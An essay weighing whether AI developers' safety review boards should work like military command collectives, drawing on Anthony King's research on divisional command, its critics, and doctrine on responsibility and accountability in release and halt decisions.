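# Should AI safety review boards be run as command collectives? Individual and collective accountability for release decisions

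## The question and the terms it depends on

A company that builds an advanced AI model has to decide whether the model is safe enough to launch, either inside the company or to the public. This release decision always concerns a model together with a particular set of safeguards, meaning the filters, usage limits and monitoring released with it. The company may give part of the work to a safety review board, which here means any standing group that assesses a model's risks before a release decision, whatever its power. People disagree about how much power the board should have and who should answer for the result.

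Suppose a developer has trained a model and plans to launch it in three weeks. Automated biology tests put the model below the company's danger threshold. Two outside specialists who spent a week with it disagree, and think it would give real help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. The filter meant to block such requests stopped most but not all of what the testers tried, and someone now has to decide whether to release the model.

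### How a release decision runs

The names of the stages vary between companies, but the order is fairly stable. The first stage is evaluation, in which staff run automated tests and experts probe the model by hand to find out what it can do and how well the safeguards hold. Someone then weighs the scores and disagreements and writes a risk assessment, which is a judgement about how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. Reviewers read it and may ask for more tests or stronger protections. The next stage is sign-off, the recorded approval that a release needs to go ahead. After the launch, staff monitor how people use the model, and evidence of problems can reopen the release decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes roughly this process, with separate written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a commitment to reassess the safeguards if new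 evidence emerges.

Sometimes there is one more stage, the halt decision, which is whether to stop or withdraw a model or agent that is already running. A release can usually wait a week, at some commercial cost, but whoever is on shift may have to decide on a halt and carry it out within the hour. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can no longer halt it, because anyone can keep a copy and run it.

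Earlier choices also settle much of a release decision before an executive signs off, and a rule about who signs doesn't cover those choices. In the example, someone set the biology threshold, someone gave the specialists one week instead of four, and someone else will write the paragraph of the risk assessment that reports their dissent.

### Three things "board" can mean

Suppose the review board has seven members and, after reading the biology results, four would launch and three would wait.

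If the board is advisory, a split among its members is information for an executive, who may launch, wait or order more tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was advisory in April 2025. It made recommendations, and the company's leadership had the final decision.

If the board decides by majority vote, the model launches when four of the seven members vote for release. Nobody above the board has to agree, and the three who voted against release are still members of the body that launched it.

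When a board can only refuse, management proposes the release and the board blocks it or lets it pass. If the board lets it pass, management still decides whether launching is wise. The outcome of the four-to-three split depends on the blocking rule; if three objections are enough to block, the model is not released. A board of this kind holds an independent veto when it sits outside the line of management.

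Real boards don't fit these types neatly. An advisory group comes close to having a veto if no executive dares to overrule it, and a group with a formal veto may never use it.

### Divisions, headquarters and the argument over command

The idea of running such a board as a "command collective" comes from the study of armies, particularly divisions. A division is a formation large enough to combine infantry, armour, artillery, engineers and supply in one force. In the US Army, a major general commands it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) puts its size at 12,000 to 16,000 soldiers, in two to five combat brigades (usually four) plus brigades for aviation, artillery, engineering and logistics. A Marine division has about 20,000. The general controls the division through a headquarters, which the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines as the commander,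 the staff, their systems and the places they work from. The staff work in sections such as intelligence, plans and operations, and a chief of staff coordinates them.

Michael Carvelli, a US Army lieutenant colonel, illustrates this work with an example in the Modern War Institute's *The Command Friction That the Army's Division-Centric Warfighting Approach Must Overcome*. A major on a division staff moves an engineer company from one brigade to another on a different Pacific island. The change takes seconds on a screen, but the receiving brigade then needs transport, fuel, maintenance, communications and protection for the company, and the brigade that lost it needs a replacement or a new plan. Carvelli complains that the Army has moved more of this work up to division level without changing the staff structure much.

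The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), accepts that one person is never well enough informed to make every important decision in combat, and could not keep up with the number of them. The Army therefore uses mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the aim and leave them to decide how to reach it. The idea goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and thought that a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and did it badly.

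But the same manual says that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. The Australian Defence Force is more explicit, giving command authority to "an individual, not an institution or group". Both armies also prefer unity of command, the principle that each force answers to one commander. Official doctrine therefore lets many people make decisions while holding one commander responsible for them. Officers and scholars disagree about how widely decisions can be shared before it no longer makes sense to hold the general answerable for them.

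### What a command collective is

In *Command in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), the sociologist Anthony King compares how major-generals ran divisions in the twentieth century with how they run them now, and argues that decision-making is already much more widely shared. Under the older practice, individual command, one person made the main decisions and answered for them, with everyone else in support. King finds that this has given way to command collectives, in which a commander, deputies, subordinates and staff share decision-making as a trained professional team. He attributes the change to modern operations, which require more decisions, of more kinds, than one person can handle.

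"Share" is a slightly misleading word for this because, as King concedes, generals are still the primary decision-makers. They delegate authority over parts of the operation to people who have a common understanding of the whole. A command collective also differs from plain mission command, under which a subordinate who knows the aim can act largely alone. King (2018) argues in *The Twenty-First Century General* that local initiative still matters in a collective, but that the team has to plan and coordinate it because each decision now affects so many others.

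A command collective therefore differs from all three boards. A deputy in a collective can decide some things in the general's name, whereas an advisory board has no authority of its own. A collective does not vote, so if four officers want to cross the river tonight and three do not, the general can side with the three. It also has no power to refuse, because everyone in it belongs to the chain of command. The Australian Defence Force expects its staff officers to give honest and independent opinions, including unpopular ones, and then to carry out the commander's decision even if they recommended something else. A headquarters team also works together every day and practises before it has to perform, while a board only gathers to read its papers and meet. This more mundane difference may matter as much as the others.

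At an AI developer, a command collective would be a standing team of evaluators and monitoring engineers, led by an executive in charge of releases, with deputies for areas such as biological misuse and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity deputy could order a retest or tighten a filter without asking anyone. The team would rehearse a halt before it needed one. The executive would still decide whether to launch. In the biology example, the executive would hear about the specialists' dissent from a deputy who had followed the tests from the start, and could ask that deputy how seriously to take it.

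Nobody seems to have proposed in print that AI safety review boards be run as command collectives. King's later book on AI, *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), is about how armed forces use the technology, not how its developers decide to release it. The closest work is probably *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which applies the principles of mission command to military teams of humans and robots. The comparison with AI developers is therefore new, and any flaws in it are not King's.

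The comparison with military command also inherits a weakness from King's work. Klitmøller and Obling (2021), in *Collective Command*, accuse King of moving from a description of how command has changed to generalisations and prescriptions about its future. Whether or not that is fair to King, it is easy to make the same mistake with AI companies. Even if every Western general now commands through a collective, it would not follow that an AI company should.

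### Responsibility and accountability

People often use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, but much of the disagreement about boards depends on the difference between them. Responsibility is the duty to see that something is done properly, and the blame or credit for how it was done. Accountability, as Mark Bovens describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a release decision, the forum might be the company's directors, a regulator or a court. A developer that publishes a long safety report has explained itself, but it is not accountable in this sense if no reader can impose consequences for a bad explanation.

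An engineer who set up the biology test wrongly is responsible for a bad test. The executive who signed is accountable for the launch, including the part of it that rested on a test the executive had no means of checking. This can look unfair, and armies accept the unfairness openly. Under the doctrine of the Australian Defence Force, commanders must answer for whatever their force does, even if they did not know of it, had no part in it and were not to blame. Its example is an American raid in Yemen in 2017 that cost a serviceman's life and an aircraft and caused civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command, who was in charge of the whole region, testified in public that he was responsible for the mission and for its losses. (He used the word "responsible" for what the manual files under accountability, so even careful institutions let the terms run together.)

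The corporate counterpart is an accountable executive, a named person who must answer for a decision even if others helped to make it. The usual reason for naming one is that groups can go wrong in two ways. The first is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. It affects the work before a decision, as when each of seven reviewers reads the risk assessment a little less carefully because six others are reading it too. The second is the problem of many hands, which arises after a bad outcome, when so many people contributed to it that an inquiry cannot fairly blame any of them.

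Careless review and a lack of accountability are separate problems, and a company can have one without the other. Seven reviewers may all work scrupulously while no one is accountable for the decision they reach together. If an executive has to sign the approval, someone will answer for the launch, but it may still go ahead without anyone having read the document properly.

### Where the three positions part

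A developer that followed King's model would have a trained team share the release decision under one head. Several of the generals King interviewed, including James Mattis and David Petraeus, rejected shared command. On their view, the developer should give the decision to one person. A third position is that an independent body should be able to block the release, whoever proposes it.

They differ on speed, responsibility and the quality of judgement. King reports that some critics of command collectives find them cumbersome and slow, while others think they weaken the commander's authority and responsibility and reduce decisions to bureaucratic consensus. The Australian Defence Force also associates large staffs with slowness and indecision. How much speed matters for an AI developer depends on the decision, since a few extra days may be harmless before a launch but very harmful during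 a halt.

The question for King's team is whether its head is truly responsible for the deputies' decisions or only signs them. With an independent body, each side can deny responsibility for releasing a dangerous model, since the executive can point to the body's consent and the body can reply that it never chose to launch the model.

Quality of judgement is the hardest of the three to settle by argument. Several people may notice a danger that one person would miss. They may also persuade one another to dismiss it, especially if they work for the same company and know the launch date. An outside body faces less of that pressure, but it probably knows the model less well than the people who built it. King's case rests mainly on the number and variety of decisions that a division needs, whereas a release ends in a single yes or no. His case applies to releases only if the earlier choices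 about thresholds, tests and safeguards are numerous and connected enough to need such a team.

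## Anthony King's case that command has become collective

King argues that generals began to share their authority because they could no longer make every decision alone. If that is the reason, his conclusion applies to an AI developer only to the extent that its leaders also face more decisions than one person can make.

### From scale to scope

King describes the battles of the twentieth century as bloody but mechanically simple, with two similar forces facing each other along a line. In the First World War, a division on the western front held at most three kilometres of that line, and usually less than two. By the end of the Cold War, a division's front had grown only to about 15 kilometres. Air power had little to do with a division's close battle, and major-generals gave no thought to cyber operations or public messaging. Speed and decisiveness mattered most, and one general with a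 few aides and a small staff could supply both.

Generals' work changed after the Cold War. When the 1st Marine Division advanced on Baghdad in 2003, the enemy attacked it along its 90-mile (about 145-kilometre) column. A division stretched out like that is clearly much harder to oversee, although the length of a column isn't the same as the width of a front. Most of the fighting took place in towns and cities. Generals also had to coordinate other services, foreign contingents and civilian agencies, and to use force precisely, because a small unit's mistake could become a political problem. King calls this a change from a problem of scale to a problem of scope.

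An invented example shows how wider scope leads to shared command. A general in 1944 who wanted to shell a crossroads needed to know where the enemy was and whether the guns could reach. A general in 2010 who wanted to strike a house in Kandahar also needed to know who lived next door, whether an allied government would object, which aircraft were free and what to tell the provincial governor afterwards. Different specialists knew these things, and each answer affected the others. For example, a different aircraft might carry a different bomb, which would change the risk to the neighbours. King concludes that a division needs more people with the authority to decide, and that these people must coordinate far more closely than commanders used to.

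The general still defines the mission, which King treats as the supreme act of command, but shares its management, meaning the organising, deploying and fighting that follow. This takes a large staff. The historian Lawrence Freedman (2019) reviews King's book in *Command: Individual or Collective?* and puts a US division headquarters at up to 400 people, ten times the number in the Second World War.

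The same split fits an AI company less well because an executive approves a release at the end, after the deputies' choices have shaped it, whereas a general defines the mission at the start.

### Four armies over a century

King calls an army's settled way of making decisions a "command regime". He identifies one that lasted from 1914 to 1991 and another that took shape in the 1990s and became obvious in Iraq and Afghanistan. To keep the comparison manageable, he looks only at major-generals in charge of army and marine divisions of about 20,000 troops in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. His cases run from the First World War to the campaigns of this century and include the counter-insurgencies in Kenya, Algeria and Vietnam. He also interviewed officers, and the interviewee numbers in his notes go above 100.

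One of King's main examples of the new regime is Nick Carter, the British major-general who commanded NATO's forces in southern Afghanistan. King worked as a special adviser in Carter's Kandahar headquarters in 2009 and 2010, according to his author page on Fifteen Eighty Four, the blog of Cambridge University Press. When Bernard Montgomery ran the British 3rd Division in France in 1940, he concentrated on making sure his officers obeyed his orders and carried them out well. Carter, by contrast, came to think that a campaign like his needed a divisional headquarters that could coordinate every part of it, and the British Army later rethought its command structures on that basis.

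King's position in Kandahar gave him details that few academics get, but it also means he is partly describing his own team. He warns that Stanley McChrystal, an American general who wrote about his own command in Baghdad, was likely to present himself in the best light. Readers could fairly apply a little of that caution to King's account of Kandahar.

Freedman also doubts that King's cases are comparable, since a divisional commander in Bosnia in 1997 dealt with political superiors, unlike one on the Somme in 1916. Montgomery faced such politics only after his promotion to higher commands. So some of the apparent change in how generals command may be a change in what divisions do, with work that once belonged to higher headquarters moving down to them.

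### Rommel in 1940 and Mattis in 2003

King's earlier article *Mission Command 2.0* (2017) allows a more detailed contrast. In 1940 Erwin Rommel commanded the 7th Panzer Division in the invasion of France. German doctrine gave subordinate commanders minimal objectives and encouraged them to improvise, and Rommel took this further than most. At the Meuse, Avesnes and Arras he acted almost independently of the two generals above him, Hermann Hoth and Hans von Kluge, who often had little idea where he was. Some historians treat this as a model of mission command, but the military theorist Shimon Naveh called it "sheer opportunism".

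James Mattis, who led the 1st Marine Division into Iraq in 2003, also believed in mission command, but he prepared very differently. In August 2002, when the division first heard it might go to Iraq, he held a rehearsal on a scale model of the country in front of his headquarters, with more than 6,000 Lego blocks standing for the division's vehicles. The marines held two more rehearsals in the Kuwaiti desert the following February, on sand models as big as Olympic swimming pools. Commanders wore coloured football jerseys so everyone could see which unit was where.

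Armies have used models like these since at least the First World War, and Mattis denies having done anything new. King is interested in how Mattis used them. The drills showed where on the route someone would have to make a decision, and let the commanders work out beforehand what they would do and what Mattis would want. Before the invasion began, they had already agreed on some of the decisions they would appear to make during it.

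The rehearsals also exposed a bad plan. The division learned that another Marine formation, Task Force Tarawa, would enter its area to secure the route around Nasiriyah. The Lego drill had covered what would happen when two forces needed the same road at the same time, so Mattis could give specific reasons for objecting. During the advance he sent staff officers to the places where trouble was expected from the drills, such as the point where the division split into separate columns.

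King's comparison is a bit uneven because he looks at Rommel's relationship with his superiors but at Mattis's relationship with his subordinates. It would be fairer to compare Rommel with one of Mattis's regimental commanders. The difference is still large, because Rommel's superiors often couldn't find him, while Mattis watched the pace of his regiments closely enough to remove a commander who moved too slowly.

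Another difficulty for King is that Mattis is one of the generals who reject the idea of shared command. Mattis may have practised what King describes but disliked the name, or the drills may have been thorough preparation by a single commander who wanted everyone to understand his thinking. The evidence fits both readings, and King accepts that two well-documented cases can only suggest a wider change.

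### McChrystal and the "rubber stamp"

McChrystal's situation in Baghdad was different again. From 2003 to 2008 he ran the US Joint Special Operations Command, which carried out counterterrorism missions against an enemy organised as a network.

King distinguishes complicated problems from complex ones. A complicated problem has many parts, but each connects to the next in a fairly simple way. Moving an army by rail is complicated because the timetable is huge and one error can wreck it, but a careful planner can work it out in advance. In a complex problem, such as the spread of a virus or a bank run, the parts interact in so many ways that the result is hard to predict. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Doubling the number of units from five to ten raises the number of pairs that can affect one another from ten to 45.

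McChrystal's staff used to wake him to approve attacks on targets. This made him feel needed, but he came to question what he added. Unless he had followed the target the night before, he usually knew only what officers had just told him. He concluded that his approval was "a rubber stamp that slowed the process" and sometimes made his forces miss the chance to act. He let local commanders carry out missions on their own authority, under a policy he called "Eyes On, Hands Off". He watched what they did and checked that it fitted his intent, but did not manage them.

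This is King's best answer to the objection that shared command is slow, because here sharing authority saved time. His 2018 reply, that there seems to be no other way to coordinate modern operations, doesn't really address speed.

Saving time at night required many hours of work during the day. McChrystal relied on a daily briefing at which every agency involved shared its view of the campaign. It began as a small video conference and grew until 7,000 people attended for two hours almost every day, or about 14,000 staff hours per briefing. McChrystal would summarise what he had heard and think it through aloud in front of everyone, at the risk of showing what he didn't know.

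McChrystal thought that simply lifting constraints was dangerous, and that people should get new authority only if they understood enough of the whole campaign to use it well. They gained that understanding through the briefing, so this was arguably more than ordinary delegation, even though a single local commander still chose whether to attack.

An executive who first reads the risk assessment on the morning of a launch is in McChrystal's old position. McChrystal's solution seems better suited to frequent decisions, such as tightening a filter or blocking an account, than to launches, which are much rarer and can be harder to undo.

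### What holds a command collective together

A company that copied only the organisation chart would miss most of what King describes. The deputies also need a common understanding of the aim. To build one, Mattis issued written guidance to his regimental and battalion commanders and his staff before the invasion, then visited the units to explain it in person. He made speed the priority because a slow advance would use up supplies and give political opposition time to grow. An officer who met something unexpected could therefore ask which option was faster. The equivalent for a release team would be a short statement of which risks the company will not accept and why, so that a deputy could decide a case nobody had foreseen.

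Common training matters too, and King uses the Israeli army to show what happens without it. Until 1973 the Israelis did well by letting practical, experienced officers improvise, but this worked less and less well in later operations in Lebanon, the West Bank and Gaza. King cites two scholars of mission command, Uzi Ben-Shalom and Eitan Shamir, who found that officers without a shared professional education followed their own understanding when they should have followed the mission. Their superiors lost faith in the system and in many cases went back to extreme central control. A safety team could fail in the same way if its biologists, security engineers and policy staff meant different things by "acceptable risk", and the executive would probably take back every decision after one bad surprise.

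Rehearsal would be the easiest part for a review board to copy, but it is perhaps the part a board is least likely to bother with. In the biology example, a team that had rehearsed would have worked out what to do if the specialists disagreed with the automated tests, and would have done so before anyone ran the tests and months before the launch. It would also have practised a halt and settled who could order one at night.

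Finally, the deputies need real authority, and the head must be able to take it back. Mattis told his officers that they were all leaders, and when someone accused him of treating subordinate commanders as equals, he admitted it. He didn't want subordinates "on a string like puppets". But he also told them not to interfere with a higher commander's intent, and he removed the officer who failed to keep up the pace. A board whose members report to different departments would have trouble copying this arrangement, because its chair may not be able to remove anyone.

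King thinks McChrystal and Mattis built the same kind of team with very different equipment, and infers that professional practice explains their teams better than technology does. McChrystal had better communications than any American commander before him, and could have used live video to control every raid himself. Mattis's division was short of equipment and had to buy commercial videophones and satellite phones.

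### Doubts about the thesis

Klitmøller and Obling argue that King slides from description into prescription, partly because he engages with management writing about collective leadership and complexity. They want researchers to look at what people do in particular headquarters and situations, including their conflicts and power struggles, which a picture of a closely united team can hide.

King's own 2018 summary gives them some support. He opens with the disappointments of Iraq and Afghanistan, and later writes that collective command has proved itself in those same campaigns. Both could be true, since a well-run headquarters can serve a bad strategy, but then he needs other evidence that the method works. The best test would compare similar divisions in similar wars under the two ways of commanding. King's history can't easily provide that comparison, because the wars and the method changed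 together.

William Mullen, a US Marine major general, comes closer to such a comparison in War on the Rocks' *Surveying the Responsibility of Command* (2019). While serving in Iraq in 2015 and 2016, he saw some division commanders who were comfortable with decentralised decisions and others who still tried to control every detail. These generals served in the same war at the same time, so Mullen thinks command still depends on the commander's personality. King could answer that the controlling generals' approach was outdated, but then he would be telling them how to command, which is what Klitmøller and Obling complain about.

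War may also be returning to an older form. *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, compares the trenches and thousands of daily casualties in Ukraine to the wars of the last century, although the armies there also use modern technology. If King is right that individual command suited large, simple battles, a return to mass fighting should bring back some individual command. This would barely weaken the comparison with AI developers, whose problem is variety more than mass, but it would make collective command look less like the final stage of a long development.

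In his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, King does not expect AI to replace the command team. He sees it mainly as a way for headquarters staff to process data. He expects people to keep making the decisions, working more closely with civilian engineers from technology companies.

NATO planners are considering a looser arrangement than King's. In *Command and Control in Multi-Domain Operations*, a course workbook from the Royal Danish Defence College, Sjøgren and Obling (2026) describe a NATO concept for operations that depend on space, cyberspace and partners outside the armed forces. Traditionally, command sets the aim and control checks how people carry it out. Under the new concept, commanders would have to lead a network of people they cannot control, by aligning their interests. Sjøgren and Obling's subtitle describes this as a move from unity of command to "unity of effort". King's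 deputies still answer to their general. An AI developer would need some of both approaches, because it can give orders to its own evaluators but can only persuade the outside specialists who test its models.

The closest empirical check on King comes from Denmark, although it concerns pairs of people and not whole headquarters. The Danish Army began to introduce "command teams" in 2018. Each consists of a commander and a senior non-commissioned officer, an experienced soldier who rose through the enlisted ranks and who, in this role, has no formal power to give orders. Andresen (2025), in *Connecting the Army Organization*, interviewed more than fifty people about how these pairs work and spent a month with a battalion headquarters in Latvia. (Obling was one of the thesis supervisors and Klitmøller is a colleague, so much of the Danish work on King comes from a small circle.)

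Andresen found that the pairs mostly worked out together what was going on and what the options were, and often made decisions together too. Yet both partners firmly believed that only the commander had the authority, and commanders tended to describe jointly formed ideas as their own. One regimental commander said that the two of them made decisions together but that it was "solely my responsibility". Andresen therefore sees a mixture of individual and collective command, and suggests that King's findings are better described as "collective mission management".

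The pairs also shared less during operations, when the commanders decided more on their own, especially at higher levels. Their joint work was mostly about morale, cohesion and running the unit. King's theory suggests the opposite pattern, since he thinks the complexity of the battlefield pushes generals to share command. The commanders usually explained that their partners lacked the training for tactical decisions. A general's operations staff does have that training, so the finding is only partial evidence against King.

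Andresen's most useful finding for a review board is about candour. One battalion commander knew that if he asked how things were going, people would say "well" even when they weren't. His non-commissioned partner could find out more, and could speak more freely than a deputy because he was outside the chain of command. Such frankness may be harder to achieve outside the Danish Army, which is fairly informal. But Andresen thinks the pairs could be this open partly because nobody doubted who was in charge. If so, a release team might share its work more easily under one clearly accountable executive.

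## The case for a single commander

The Danish commanders in Andresen's study shared much of their thinking but kept authority for themselves. Some of the best-known generals King interviewed think sharing decisions is a mistake.

### What the generals told King

When King interviewed James Mattis in June 2016, Mattis opposed any attempt to make decisions in boards and warned, "The enemy will dance around you." David Petraeus had been just as firm that January, saying, "There is one commander. He is the guy." He said everyone else is there in support. A Marine brigadier general who had served under Mattis in Iraq was more worried about commitment than speed. The officer said that a commander has to own the mission, and that "if he is just a board member, the mission does not get actualized".

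Rupert Smith, who led a British division in the 1991 Gulf War, made a different objection in October 2015. He accepted that the changes King described might be happening, but added, "But they shouldn't be." This is harder for King to answer than a flat denial, because his case studies can show that generals have come to share decisions, but not that they were right to.

These are short extracts from longer interviews, and King doesn't say how many of his interviewees agreed, only that the generals' subordinates often did. Still, the objections are awkward for him because of who made them. The historian Allan Millett (2020), reviewing the book in *Joint Force Quarterly*, names Smith, Mattis and Nick Carter as King's exemplars of modern command, and two of the three reject the theory that their careers are supposed to illustrate. Millett describes their method as "delegated authority and undelegated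 responsibility", and thinks King's version of it sounds like decision by committee.

King attributes some of the resistance to the heroic image that generals like to project. This may be partly true, but generals who care about their image can still be right about boards. King also grants that the objectors "have a point", partly because the idea of a collective seems to relieve generals of legal and moral responsibility for their orders.

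The objection is that boards are slow and that nobody answers for their decisions. These problems can occur separately. A committee with a strict chair may take a month to reach a decision, but leave no doubt about who made it. Five colleagues may agree on something disastrous in ten minutes and afterwards each believe that someone else proposed it. Putting one person in charge would help the five colleagues more than the committee.

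### Storr's slow headquarters

The fullest account of slowness comes from Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer who spent a year studying command posts for a defence research agency around 2000 and has observed them less formally since. In *Ten Years Observing Command And Control*, Storr (2015) describes a coalition corps headquarters that someone closely involved called a perfect planning machine whose wheels "never touched the ground". When a community project was proposed in Baghdad, the headquarters needed six days just to plan and schedule the briefings required before a brigadier general would approve it. On the fifth day, someone noticed that an insurgent militia was already doing the same thing, and the headquarters dropped the plan.

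Storr reports that many headquarters have more than doubled in size since about 2003, mostly for bad reasons. For example, coalition partners had officers to send, word processors made it easy to write long orders, and headquarters no longer had to stay small enough to move often, as they had in the Cold War. One British brigade headquarters coped badly with the invasion of Iraq after the army had expanded it well beyond its peacetime size. Storr blames poor training, but the army concluded that the headquarters had been too small and enlarged all the others.

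A bigger staff also creates more work for itself. The head of planning at one headquarters in Afghanistan worked up to 16 hours and issued up to ten short orders a day. Only about one order in 15 changed the task of even a single infantry section.

Storr also said, in a lecture summarised in the Royal Signals Institution's *Something Rotten* (2026), that committees tend to settle on the option everyone can agree on, which may not be the best one. The seven divided reviewers in the biology example might all agree to launch with a slightly tighter filter, even if none of them thinks it answers the specialists' worry. The danger would then be about the same as before.

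Storr also doubts King's explanation for the change, which is that war has grown more complex. In *Command and Control (C2) Within the Land Component*, Storr (2000) noted that people explain the growth of headquarters since the Second World War in the same way, and asked how much more complex war really is. If he is right to be sceptical, some of the coordination that occupies a modern staff exists only because the staff is so big, and King would be treating part of the problem as a solution.

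Much of this evidence is Storr's own experience, and several of his stories come from unnamed colleagues. He gives no sample of headquarters and no measured times. For years he has also asked audiences of officers whether headquarters are too large, their orders too complex and their work too slow, and nearly everyone agrees. Their agreement is useful evidence, although the questions are leading. At least one army has acted on similar views. According to a summary of Storr's *The Changing Character of Command*, every battlegroup and formation in the Australian Army cut back its organisation and processes within a year. The summary doesn't cover whether decisions improved.

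A bigger problem for the generals is that the six days in the Baghdad story were spent preparing to ask one person for a signature, not reaching a collective decision. A major with authority to approve small projects might have settled the matter in an afternoon. McChrystal had found the same fault in his own approvals. Storr himself complains that senior staff officers slow the work down and sometimes take decisions that their juniors know are flawed. He would run a corps headquarters with a lieutenant general, a colonel as chief of staff and perhaps one other senior officer, and let trained majors do nearly everything else. He even concludes that small teams of experts deliver command best, which is fairly close to King's model but with far fewer people.

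### The arithmetic of coordination

Storr thinks every working group has a best size, because each added person shares the work but needs briefing. He cites Brooks' law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's rule that adding people to a late project makes it later.

The reason is the same rapid growth in pairs that makes complex problems unpredictable. In a group of n people, each person can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, 12 people form 66, and a headquarters of 400 forms 79,800.

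Coordinating a team's work can cause delay. Suppose a risk assessment would take one person 60 hours. A team can split the work evenly, but every pair of members must spend an hour together making their parts fit.

| People | Links | Hours of work each | Hours of meetings each | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 28 | 7.5 | 7 | 14.5 |
| 12 | 66 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
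| 20 | 190 | 3 | 19 | 22 |

A group of eight finishes fastest. Twelve people take as long as five, but use 192 hours of staff time instead of 80. These numbers depend on the assumptions, and the best size would be much larger if each pair needed only ten minutes.

Putting one person in the middle reduces the number of links. If 11 subordinates talk only to their commander, a group of 12 has 11 links instead of 66. This is probably the best argument for individual command on grounds of speed. But the commander is part of all 11 links, so if each takes an hour a day, the commander spends 11 hours on them before making a decision. A group can also reduce its links by dividing into teams. Three teams of four have six links each, and if only the team leaders talk across teams, that adds three more, for a total of 21.

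So the number of links is a problem for large groups in which everyone must consult everyone, whether or not they have a commander. King describes command collectives as "dense" communities, and density slows them down. A commander and six deputies have 21 links, which is manageable. If the 30 people who work for them also expect a say, there are 666 links.

Each link takes less effort with practice. Storr notes that in Normandy in 1944 the Allied 21st Army Group routinely used radios and well-drilled procedures to bring the fire of up to 12 artillery battalions, from three nations, onto one target within five minutes. He uses the example to play down modern technology, but it also supports King's argument, because it shows that many people can coordinate very fast once they have rehearsed what to say to one another.

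King and Storr disagree about how much of this preparation is useful. King puts great weight on the "decision point", the kind of moment that Mattis's drills identified in advance. Staff list possible responses to it in a table called a decision support matrix, according to an article on Wavell Room, a British military website. Storr would throw out the similar tables that staffs use to synchronise their units, and thinks that if a staff has to war-game its options, the plan is too complicated. For an AI developer, how much preparation is useful probably depends on the decision. A halt is predictable enough to prepare on one page, but listing every way an evaluation might go wrong would take a team months.

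### Freedman on who takes the blame

The other half of the objection, which Storr's complaints don't cover, is that nobody answers for a collective decision. Freedman makes that case in his 2019 review. He begins by asking what is new about collective command, since senior commanders have always ordered people to give orders to others. If a general hands some decisions to deputies and keeps the rest, Freedman doesn't see why King calls this collective rather than delegation.

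Part of the dispute is about what command means. Under the British Army's definition, which King quotes, command is the authority that an individual lawfully holds over subordinates, together with responsibility and accountability. A superior gives that authority to the individual, who keeps it however many people help. King looks mainly at who makes decisions, and many people in a headquarters can share in those while the legal authority stays with the commander. The two men could therefore watch the same general and disagree about whether command was collective.

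In Freedman's view, a good leader consults widely, listens to dissent and trusts people to get on with their work. He compares Winston Churchill with his successor as British prime minister, Clement Attlee, who behaved like the chairman of a board of strong-minded people yet never avoided a hard decision. Some decisions set one part of an organisation against another because resources are scarce, and somebody has to disappoint the losers. Freedman thinks attempts at truly collective leadership rarely work and often become power struggles.

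Freedman's main worry is that in a collective nobody may be accountable for failure. As well as taking the blame, somebody has to keep decisions moving, make sure people carry them out, and explain the reasons for them to superiors and subordinates. If the team fails, he writes, the leader "will take the rap". He concludes that one can accept everything King says about complexity and teamwork and still agree with Mattis and Petraeus.

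King replied in the same journal with *A Response to Lawrence Freedman*. His book already provides grounds for a defence, since in it he accepts that generalship has always involved cooperation and claims only that the degree is new. In ordinary delegation, a general can put one colonel in charge of a bridge and another in charge of the supply road, and each can decide alone. King thinks the members of a collective can't work this way because each decision affects too many others.

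This suggests a rough test for a release team. If the cybersecurity deputy can tighten a filter without affecting anyone else's work, Freedman is right to call this delegation. But if the biology deputy accepts a weak test result because the cybersecurity deputy has promised to check users' identities, the two have made one decision together, and "delegation" no longer quite describes it. Freedman's worry is also strongest here, because each deputy can later blame a failure on the other's part of the decision.

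### What a commander cannot hand over

Under military doctrine, the two deputies' commander answers for both. The U.S. Army's regulation on command policy, *AR 600–20* (2025), makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. It also has them assign portions of both authority and responsibility to subordinate commanders and staff, and lets them hold those people responsible for their actions, but commanders cannot hand over the overall responsibility. The usual summary, that a commander may delegate authority but not responsibility, is therefore a little too simple.

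When a commander delegates a decision under this rule, the subordinate becomes responsible for it and the commander remains responsible too. If a colonel ignores the engineers and a bridge collapses, the colonel answers to the general for the collapse. The general answers to the next headquarters for the collapse and for having chosen and supervised the colonel. The doctrine doesn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, as people who fear that sharing decisions will dilute it tend to do.

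The Australian Defence Force sensibly holds that people can be responsible for an outcome only if they have the power and the recognised authority to do what others expect of them. An executive who signs releases but cannot postpone one does not meet this condition, and an inquiry would learn little from the signature.

Commanders' criminal liability is narrower than their responsibility under the doctrine. Australia's criminal code makes them liable for a subordinate's war crime only if they either knew about it or were reckless as to whether it was happening or about to happen, and then failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report it. Under the doctrine too, accountability is mostly not about punishment, because most errors come from misunderstood expectations or a lack of capability. Too much enforcement makes people afraid to fail and discourages initiative. A commander who answers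 for everything therefore usually has to explain what went wrong and fix it, and may lose the post.

Superiors do not always insist on even that much accountability. The Australian manual discusses accountability because an official inquiry into the conduct of Australian forces in Afghanistan found a shortcoming in the earlier doctrine. According to King, the journalist Tom Ricks complained that the US armed forces almost never removed their own failing commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan. Civilian leaders were responsible for most of the removals that did happen. The exception was Mattis's dismissal of a regimental commander in 2003, which was unusual enough to make the front pages. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq War sat for seven years before it criticised Jock Stirrup, a former head of the armed forces, and King calls such public criticism of a senior British officer almost unprecedented.

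All these forces gave command to individuals, but they often lacked the other half of accountability as Bovens defines it, a forum willing to ask questions and impose consequences. Naming one executive at an AI company would make it easier to know whom to question, but it wouldn't ensure that the directors question that person.

### How much of the objection reaches King's model

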